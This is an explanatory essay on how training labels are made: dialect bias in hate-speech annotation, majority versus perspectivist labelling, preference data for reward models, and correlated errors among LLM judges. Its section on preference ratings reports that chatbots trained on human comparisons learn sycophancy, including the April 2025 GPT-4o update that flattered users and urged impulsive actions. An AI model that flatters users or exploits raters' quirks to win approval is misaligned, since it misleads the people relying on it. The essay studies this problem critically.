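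Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found much the same pattern in five datasets, including those two. Their classifiers flagged AAE tweets more often than White-aligned ones in nine of eleven comparisons, and the two exceptions were categories for racism. The largest ratio was for "offensive", at 17.3% of AAE tweets against 6.5% of White-aligned ones. A classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists still called AAE tweets sexist about twice as often. The tweets being compared had no human labels, so real differences in what people wrote may explain part of the gaps. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same keyword, most of the gaps shrank but did not disappear.

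### Telling labellers about the dialect

These correlations don't show whether labellers misjudged AAE or whether the AAE tweets in the collections really were more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which three groups of labellers saw the same 1,351 tweets with different instructions. The first group got no information about dialect, the second learned each tweet's probable dialect, and the third had to consider the writer's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

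| Instructions | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Told the dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Asked to consider the writer's race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Only the instructions had changed, so the fall in the first column must come from the labellers. (The smaller fall in the second column was statistically significant only for the instruction about race.) The lower figures aren't necessarily the right ones. Three-quarters of the labellers were White, and some may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. But a labeller who doesn't know that a phrase is ordinary in the writer's dialect is missing a relevant fact that takes almost no effort to supply.

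A developer who can't collect new labels can try to change the model. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of AAE. This substantially reduced false positives on AAE tweets, with little effect on hate speech detection. Like Isley and colleagues' admissions rubric, the method works by limiting the model's use of the feature that the labellers reacted to.

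### What labellers believe

In the first of two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone. One questionnaire measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

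People who scored high on racist beliefs were much less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. They were only slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Nothing the researchers measured was significantly related to rating the AAE posts as offensive. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

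Black and white labellers did not differ detectably in how they rated AAE. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites this research as evidence that non-Black labellers are more likely to rate AAE as toxic, but the researchers who ran the studies expected that result and did not find it. Recruiting more Black labellers may therefore do less to correct the labels on AAE than one would think. However, only 13% of labellers in the first study and 20% in the second were Black, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

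Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people high in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those given by people low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call this part a pilot study.

### Newer models

The 2019 classifier scores are dated, but newer tests still find differences between dialects. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, scored AAE text as 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight large language models and found that they were more likely to continue AAE text in standard English, especially after constructions such as "ain't nobody". Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected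 Dialects*, found that reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training, often gave higher scores to standard English too. Favouring standard English is a related fault, but we can't infer from it how often such a model would flag an AAE tweet as offensive.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) provides more direct evidence about large models as moderators, this time in Arabic. The researchers collected 6,731 YouTube comments in the Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan dialects. For each dialect, three native speakers labelled the comments as sexist or not. The researchers then compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with smaller Arabic models they had trained on these labels.

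GPT-5.6 Terra matched the majority labels slightly better overall than the smaller models did, but 71 to 86% of its errors were false alarms, compared with 42 to 58% of theirs. The researchers examined 89 comments that it wrongly flagged and the smaller models got right. Of these, 35 gave women religious or moral advice about modesty, such as telling a "sister" that the hijab is obligatory. All three labellers had called 23 of the 35 not sexist. The model's instructions included the labellers' definition of sexism, so the wording of the task can't fully explain the difference. A company that used the model to moderate Saudi or Egyptian comments would be applying a standard that local labellers mostly don't share, though some people would defend its verdicts, since feminists often criticise rules about women's dress.

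### What a majority vote hides

Suppose ten people label a remark. Eight belong to a group whose members object to such remarks 20% of the time, and two belong to a group whose members object 90% of the time. The mean rate of objection is

(8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 34%,

so the majority label is "not offensive". (If the ten decide independently, the objectors outnumber the rest only about 5% of the time.) A model trained on that label learns that the remark is harmless, although nearly everyone in the second group objects to it. With five labellers from each group the mean would be 55%, and "offensive" would be ahead. The words of the remark are the same in both cases.

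Splits like this are common. In HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, labellers disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in an English collection of tweets, one labeller called 10.5% of the tweets they saw sexist and another 93%. Different groups of labellers saw different tweets, about 57 each, but neither that nor chance is likely to explain such a wide range.

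In most hate speech datasets, it is impossible to check which groups of labellers outvoted others. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of these datasets, found that more than half gave no information about their labellers' demographics. Most datasets combined the labellers' answers into one label, 48 of them by simple majority, and nine discarded the items on which labellers disagreed.

### The case for one written rule

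A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and two people who post the same words should get the same decision. This calls for what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive labelling, where all labellers apply one standard. If they disagree, the instructions are unclear or someone has misapplied them, and the remedy is to fix the instructions. Descriptive labelling instead asks labellers for their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be right, depending on what the dataset is for, but that most datasets fail to choose. Those datasets neither survey opinion properly nor apply one standard consistently.

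Their best argument for the prescriptive approach is that it puts the standard in writing. If a company publishes its instructions, users can read them, find the sentence they object to and argue for changing it. They can't do that with the unstated opinions of a few hundred anonymous workers.

Röttger and colleagues also tested how instructions affect labelling. They randomly divided 60 labellers into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table gives each group's Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees.

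| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Labellers given the short definition disagreed as much as those asked for their personal opinion, and broadly about the same tweets. A developer who writes two sentences of guidance and then takes a majority vote is therefore probably still collecting personal opinions.

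Work on memes is loosely consistent with this result. *AHA-Memes* (2026) used a strict definition under which an Arabic meme is hateful only if it targets a protected category, however rude it is otherwise. Pairs of labellers reached a kappa of 0.91. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.28 for Spanish and English memes labelled simply as sexist or not. The languages, the subject and the type of kappa also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the definition alone.

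Researchers can also find out which instruction needs work. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) split the task of finding sales arguments in commercial documents into yes-or-no criteria, then looked at how the votes divided whenever at least one person said yes. Most of the unstable votes came from a few criteria, which researchers could then rewrite. The method would also suit moderation.

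Agreement doesn't make a label valid, however. Labellers who followed a rule that every swear word is offensive would all mark "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive. Somebody also has to choose the rule, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice may ignore minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. Detailed guidelines don't remove all disagreement either. Bazaid and Zubiaga's labellers had descriptions of eight types of sexism and five types of comment that are not sexist, with examples in their own dialect, and they still disagreed on 34% of the comments.

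### The case for keeping every answer

Perspectivists reply that a majority vote shows which group had more labellers, not whether a remark is offensive. Abuse often targets minorities, so the people with the most relevant experience will usually lose the vote. Storing only the majority label permanently loses the individual answers, whereas keeping them requires no extra labelling and still lets a developer work out the majority later.

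*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) takes the distinction between weak and strong perspectivism from Cabitza and colleagues. Weak perspectivism gives labellers different weights but still produces a single label, as Dawid and Skene's algorithm does. Strong perspectivism keeps the whole distribution of answers and makes it the prediction target.

The simplest way to do this is with soft labels. If a share s of labellers object, the developer trains the model to output s instead of 0 or 1. Its loss for a prediction p is

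−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = s, so the best prediction for the remark above is 0.34. With the majority label, it would be 0. According to Sirotkina, replacing the majority label with s requires changing one line of code in standard software.

A soft label doesn't record who objected, so a label of 34% could also come from a uniform group in which everyone objects 34% of the time. Davani and colleagues (2022) therefore gave the model a separate output for each labeller. All the outputs share one network that reads the text, but each learns from one person's answers. The developer can combine the predictions into a majority vote or examine how they differ.

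Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, also models individual labellers but lets the developer choose the make-up of a panel, for instance five people from each group. The system then predicts how such a panel would judge the post. The table shows what an accurate model of each kind would output for the remark.

| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Not offensive |
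| Soft label | 34% object |
| One prediction per labeller | Eight people with a 20% chance of objecting, two with a 90% chance |
| Jury with five from each group | 55% object |

The last row shows both the appeal and the difficulty of juries. A panel's make-up always affects the label, and with a jury somebody has to state it openly. But with these two groups, "offensive" wins whenever the second group has more than about 43% of the seats, so whoever chooses the jury can often determine the label.

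These methods have brought fairly small gains. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained their smaller Arabic models with majority labels, soft labels or one output per labeller. All three approaches predicted the majority label about equally well. The average error in predicting what share of labellers would call a comment "sexist" was 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with separate outputs. Soft labels mostly brought predictions closer to the labellers' judgements on disputed comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones, as would happen if the models had become less confident about everything.

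None of the models could reliably identify the comments that people disagreed about. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best scored 0.67, while a simple model based on word frequencies scored about 0.6. Software therefore can't yet be relied on to classify the clear cases and send the disputed ones to a person, which would otherwise be a natural compromise.

Larger models don't necessarily match the spread of human answers better. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, compared models from two families on 300 TikTok posts. On the question of whether a post was intolerant, the medium-sized model in each family matched that spread better than the largest one did.

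### How much demographics explain

Juries usually rely on categories such as age, sex and race, so their value depends on how well these categories predict what people find offensive. Researchers need many labels per item to measure this well. DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, contains chatbot conversations that people judged for safety. The version used in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) has 123 labels per item. If 34% of people would object to an item, an estimate from 123 people has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 27 points for an estimate from three people.

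Agreement in these data was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but demographics predicted little of the variation. Even 123 labels are too few for finer questions, because the labellers fell into 48 combinations of demographic characteristics, averaging fewer than three people each.

Most other recent tests also found weak effects:

- *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that telling language models a labeller's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve their predictions of that person's ratings, even after further training. Training on the person's own earlier answers helped by a relatively large margin.
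- In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), gender had no significant effect on labels once the analysis allowed for differences between individual labellers and tweets.
- *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found detectable but generally small effects in labels on posts about American elections. People further to the right were slightly more likely to call a post hate speech.
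- *Who and What?* (2026) analysed two datasets and found no single characteristic that predicted ratings. In one of them, however, age and ideology mattered in combination. Older conservatives gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger ones, and among liberals it was the other way round.

Different methods of analysis can produce different answers from the same dataset. *Who and What?* used two datasets, one of which was POPQUORN. The study that analysed DICES had also analysed POPQUORN, and had found that age and occupation did help to predict its offensiveness ratings.

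These results are compatible with the strong effect of racist beliefs partly because demographics are a poor proxy for beliefs. In Sap and colleagues' study of 641 people, Black labellers rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than white labellers did, but the correlation between race and rating was only about 0.1. The correlation between racist beliefs and rating was −0.51. Choosing a jury by race may therefore not produce the intended mix of opinions.

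Effects can also cancel out when researchers pool different kinds of post. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared labellers from the group a post was about with labellers from outside it. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. The targeted group is therefore often not the more sensitive one, though there may be other good reasons to trust its judgement.

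Some researchers now avoid demographics or use them cautiously. The study of sexist tweets groups labellers by how they label, for example by how often they say yes. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) gives a language model the labeller's demographics but instructs it never to infer an opinion from an identity. The model must also expect the labeller to judge a post as the general public would, unless the post gives a reason to expect a difference.

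### Keeping mistakes as well as opinions

The main objection to perspectivism is that some disagreement is just error, so a model that learns every labeller's answer will learn the mistakes too. Labellers miss sarcasm, skim long posts and press the wrong button. Röttger and colleagues accept that when labellers give their own opinions, there is no specified right answer to distinguish a mistake from an unusual view.

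Developers can estimate how often labellers make mistakes. Bazaid and Zubiaga mixed clear-cut comments into the work, and their labellers got 98.3% of them right. They also repeated 96 comments in later sessions, and labellers gave the same answer 93.4% of the time. If mistakes are random, this implies that each labeller makes one on about 3.4% of comments. Mistakes alone would then split the three labellers on about 10% of comments, but they split on 34%. This calculation is rough, because people make more mistakes on difficult comments and may remember their first answer. It still suggests that most of the disagreement in this dataset did not come from carelessness.

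Consistency doesn't prove that an answer reflects a considered view, though. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied the four labellers of VariErr, the dataset Chew and colleagues used to test whether labellers share one truth. A program could identify the labeller 57% of the time from one answer and its explanation, and 96% of the time from 50 combined. The labellers clearly had stable habits, but someone who has misunderstood the instructions will also misapply them consistently.

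Other disagreements come from missing information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguous posts from those on which people hold different views. A post about taking "this bitch" out may refer to a person or a dog, and more context would settle which. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. Only the second kind of disagreement is worth preserving as a difference in perspective. Many of the AAE tweets probably belong to the first kind. A line in the instructions brought the original 42.5% down to 33.1%, so a developer who stored the original figure as a soft label would be treating unfamiliarity with a dialect as a point of view.

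Better instructions and quality checks won't correct for a labeller who understands an anti-Black post and sees nothing wrong with it. This labeller would probably pass test items that have clear answers and nothing to do with race, and give the post the same label a month later. Researchers who want to know what Americans think should keep that label. A company choosing which posts to remove has to decide whether to count it, and writing a rule, picking a jury and taking the majority vote of whoever signed up are all ways of deciding.

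## Preference ratings for chatbots, by people and by models

People who label posts for a moderator at least know which quality they are judging. Chatbot developers usually ask labellers which of two answers is better, which is a vaguer question. The developers want to measure some mixture of helpfulness, truth and harmlessness, but they record which answer a labeller picked in the time available.

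### From choices to a reward

A chatbot in training needs a score for each answer it writes, and a pile of comparisons doesn't supply one. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer A a score r(A). They link the scores to the labellers' choices with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

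Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As with soft labels for offensive remarks, the best prediction matches the labellers' split, so if 60% of them pick A, the predicted probability settles at 0.6. The gap in reward is then

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The gap comes to 0.41 whatever the labellers' reasons were:

| The labellers | Share who pick A |
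|---|---|
| Everyone finds A slightly better and picks it six times in ten | 60% |
| 60% much prefer A, and 40% find it unacceptable | 60% |
| 20% prefer A, and the rest see no difference and pick at random | 20% + 40% = 60% |
| A is false; 20% notice, and three-quarters of the rest pick it because it sounds more confident | ¾ × 80% = 60% |

Hiring more labellers would only measure the 0.41 more precisely.

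In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model. If training reaches the optimum, it multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A rather than B by exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β). If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 1, the chatbot ends up giving A 60% of the time, as often as the labellers chose it. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the chatbot gives A 98% of the time, including in the case in the table's last row, where A is false.

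### What labellers reward

Early studies suggest that the last row is plausible. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to pick an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models also sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that an assertive tone distorted how many factual errors labellers perceived. Answer length also matters. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) rewarded a model only for longer answers and reproduced much of the improvement from an ordinary reward model.

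The chatbots in these studies are long out of date. But the habits are those of the human raters, so they will probably affect any newer model trained on the same kind of comparison unless its developer corrects for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it completely three days later, because it had made the chatbot sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as winning approval by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of giving better answers. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

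OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse.

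This could happen when a developer adds rewards together. If a flattering answer scores 0.3 below a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 above it on clicks, the flattering answer wins once the clicks have more than 0.6 times the primary signal's weight. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports what happened when the company removed only the clicks, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

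The accounts also leave it unclear how new the practice was. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training, while the second says the update introduced the data as an additional reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought this was the first such use and called any use of thumbs-up data "risky".

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the chatbot, so it had much the same weakness as the new reward. The three managers' biased reviews caused the same problem by supplying both the training labels and the test.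 The useful warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' signals were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches on testers' judgement even when the metrics look good. These changes are sensible because they bring in evidence other than users' approval. Its plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction is less convincing, because somebody can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that endorses a bad decision.

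### Whose preferences

Clicks come from users who choose to click, and paid comparisons come from people the company hires. A reward model trained on the pooled choices gives the larger group of raters more influence, as a majority vote does when labellers judge whether remarks are offensive.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to find out how much it matters which people set the norms for a chatbot. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and stated preferences, and had them rate answers in about 8,000 live conversations with 21 language models. They concluded that it does matter. PRISM lets a developer see whose preferences a reward reflects, which anonymous comparisons do not. However, the participants were English-speaking online workers, so the sample is less varied than it sounds.

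People can also only choose among the answers they see. If both answers in a comparison express the same values, a labeller with different values cannot show it. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. The researchers therefore generated deliberately varied answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons of them. Much of the disagreement would have stayed hidden if they had only recruited a more diverse set of labellers.

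### Models as labellers

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly ask a language model to judge the answers instead. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that these judges gave inconsistent scores to the same item from one run to the next. Averaging several runs reduces this inconsistency, but it doesn't remove the errors a model makes every time, and other models often make the same ones.

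*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less independent of one another when used as judges.

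Shared errors distort a judge's scores. Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, which are right 80% of the time. A weaker model is right 60% of the time, and both are wrong on 15% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge gives the weaker model 9 points for wrong answers. It also marks the model wrong on the 5% of questions that only the model got right, so the final score is 64%. A stronger model, right 90% of the time, loses credit whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. If both are wrong on 7% of questions, and again give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the stronger model scores about 81%. The measured gap between the two models is then 17 points, although the true gap is 30. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the leaderboard data, where judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves,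 especially those from the same company.

A panel of different models is the usual remedy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one statement follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. (By the same measure, human labellers scored 5.8 on these items.) The panel matched the majority human label on 72.0% of items, and its best member did so on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's algorithm and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers.

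Kohli counts any departure from the majority of 100 people as an error, which is harsh on disputed items. If people split 55 to 45 and all nine models choose the minority reading, Kohli counts nine shared errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, avoid this by comparing the full distributions of the models' and the people's votes. A random sample of m people misses the human distribution by an average squared error of J/m, where J is the error for one person, so a panel of models with an error of E is worth J/E people. On three sets of items, 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Adding more models of the same kind would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

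A panel of 32 models that is worth only two to four people is inefficient but still useful, because many datasets have only three labels per item. Li and colleagues got more from choosing the judges well. In panels of five or seven, they replaced up to two of the individually most accurate models with weaker ones that made different errors. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56% and slightly improved its accuracy.

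Researchers don't know how much of the overlap comes from shared training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. Those correlations overstate the problem. If two excellent forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 0.7 in the same direction, even though neither made a mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of judge. The possible causes it lists include shared training, reading the instructions too literally and a tendency to avoid top marks, but its data couldn't show how much each contributed.

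### When several answers are defensible

Developers normally check how often a model judge agrees with people before relying on it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this check can favour the wrong judge if labellers must pick one answer when they would accept several.

Suppose 20% of people consider a comment toxic, 50% consider it harmless, and 30% think either label is reasonable but choose "harmless" if they have to pick. Judge X's answers over repeated runs split the same way, except that it chooses "toxic" when it rates both labels as reasonable. Judge Y never rates both as reasonable.

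| | Only "toxic" | Only "harmless" | Either | Picks "toxic" when forced | Would accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge X | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge Y | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Y matches people perfectly when both models are judged by forced choices, and X looks far too strict. But if a company wants to remove any comment that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic, X makes the right decision here and Y makes the wrong one.

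More forced choices won't reveal this. Guerdan and colleagues proved that infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same forced choices, unless the instructions specify what to do when more than one answer applies. The simplest fix is to add a clearly defined "maybe", or a "tie" when labellers compare two answers. A tie option would also separate the third row of the earlier table, where most labellers saw no difference, from the other three.

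Guerdan and colleagues report that, in tests on 11 tasks with nine models, the usual checks selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the new method. In an earlier version of the paper, which used eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked seventh when the researchers checked it against forced choices.

These results depend on a guess about which other answers the human labellers would have accepted. Nobody had asked them, so the researchers tried a range of values based on how the models behaved, and the size of the benefit varies across that range. One existing method, which compares the full distributions of forced choices, did nearly as well if fewer than about 20 to 30% of the people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Marking every acceptable answer takes labellers more effort, but a developer need not ask for this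 across the whole dataset. Having both kinds of rating for just 100 items gave almost the full benefit.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A developer who knows that a judge is flawed can still use its labels, provided the aim is to estimate something about the whole dataset. Suppose a model labels 100,000 chatbot answers and flags 12% as harmful. The developer picks 500 at random and has people label them carefully. The model flagged 62 of the 500 and the people flag 45, with 40 in common. The model therefore raised 22 false alarms and missed 5 harmful answers, a net excess of 17 in 500, or 3.4 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12 − 3.4 = 8.6%. In general,

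estimate = average model label for all items + average of (human label − model label) in the sample.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) reviews a family of methods built on this idea. If the developer checks some kinds of answer more often than others, the methods weight each difference by one over the item's chance of selection. They need no assumption about the model's errors because they use the random sample to estimate the errors' total. The errors can be frequent, prejudiced or the same as every other model's.

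They do require the human labels to be correct. That is a reasonable assumption when people label whether an answer contains a phone number, but much less so when they label which of two answers is better. If the people who label the 500 items all prefer confident answers, the correction will move the estimate towards that preference.

The saving in human labels is also modest. In the example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.3 for the 500 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the model would take about 770 human labels, so the model's 100,000 labels reduce the number needed by roughly a third. Kohli cites a 2025 proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

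### Three imperfect labels and no correct ones

Some projects can't afford 500 careful labels, or have nobody they trust to supply them. For these cases Egami and Shin developed a method called DMM, which combines yes-or-no labels from at least three models and needs no correct answers. With three models it works roughly like this:

1. Estimate how often each model answers "yes" when the truth is yes (t) and when the truth is no (f). As in Dawid and Skene's algorithm, the evidence is the pattern of agreement, but here t and f can also vary with features of the text, such as its length or style. Three models can produce eight patterns of answers, which give seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: t and f for each model, and the share of items whose true label is yes.
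2. Rescale each model's answer x, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, to M = (x − f) / (t − f). If t is 0.9 and f is 0.2, a "yes" becomes 1.14 and a "no" becomes −0.29. These values average exactly 1 over the true yeses and 0 over the true noes.
3. Combine the three rescaled answers into H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃, and use H in place of the true label in the analysis.

If the models err independently, the average of a product equals the product of the averages, so H averages 3 − 2 = 1 for a true yes and 0 for a true no. A single M has the same averages, but H is less sensitive to small mistakes in step 1. If bad estimates of t and f make each M average 1.05 for a true yes, H averages 3(1.05)² − 2(1.05)³ = 0.992, so an error of 5% shrinks to less than 1%.

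The method can estimate a share or a relationship across a dataset, but it can't determine whether a particular answer is harmful, because H can be negative or greater than 1 for any one item.

Egami and Shin first tested DMM on simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements, generated so that the models' errors were independent. They estimated how much more often advertisements on Facebook were positive than those on television. When they treated the majority vote of three models as the truth, the 95% confidence interval contained the right answer in only 1.8% of 500 runs, compared with 94.8% with DMM. Using the majority vote of 15 models raised the 1.8% to only 53.8%.

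Their second test used real labels for 1,412 online complaints in China. It measured how accusing prefecture officials of wrongdoing affects whether a complaint gets reported upwards. Experts had labelled every complaint, which gave the researchers a benchmark.

| Labels used | Estimated effect | How often the 95% interval contained the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels for every complaint | −1.04 | (benchmark) |
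| One model's labels, uncorrected (three models) | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Model labels corrected with 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |
| DMM, with no expert labels | −0.84 | 86% |

DMM did far better than taking any model's labels at face value, and it came impressively close to the benchmark without any expert labels. But its intervals missed the benchmark 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

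The method assumes that once we know an item's true label and its recorded features, knowing one model's answer doesn't help us predict another's. This assumption can hold even when models err often, but it fails when they share errors. If the models tend to flag the same harmless answers, DMM will treat many of those unanimous flags as correct and underestimate the models' false alarms, as happened with the hearing tests.

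Models that share training data could easily fail in this way. If they all learned from web pages that treat a harmless idiom as an insult, they will tend to flag the same sentences. Recording a text's dialect lets DMM account for models that flag that dialect more often, but not for models that all wrongly flag the same idiom within it. The judges in Kohli's panel came from seven model families, and item difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. This is a reason not to take Egami and Shin's assumption for granted, though it doesn't show that the assumption fails, because difficulty is a cruder measure than the detailed text features they recommend.

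They suggest choosing models from different families and treating several models from one family as a single labeller. Human labellers can form another group even if they are less accurate than the models, because they probably make different mistakes. Contrary to this advice, the test on Chinese complaints used two versions of GPT-4 among its three models, which may be one reason the intervals fell short.

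With three models, the data are just enough to estimate the unknowns, so nothing is left to test the independence assumption. Four models give 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, so a poor fit would show that something is wrong. A good fit wouldn't prove independence. If there is serious doubt, Egami and Shin recommend collecting some correct labels and using them to correct DMM's estimate.

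## Emotions read from faces, and what the law asks of labels

Checking a model against a few correct labels works only if somebody can supply them. If a photograph shows a stranger scowling, only the stranger could say what they were feeling. Companies still sell software that assigns an emotion to whoever is on camera. Researchers disagree about whether a face contains enough information for any person or program to identify the emotion correctly, so the problem may be with the model's input as well as its labels.

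### How a face gets its label

Developers usually label emotion datasets in one of two ways. They either ask people to pose, for instance by looking angry, and use the instruction as the label, or they collect photographs and film clips and ask strangers to choose an emotion from a short list, typically anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Neither method records what the person in the picture felt, because people who pose usually feel nothing in particular and the strangers are guessing from what they see.

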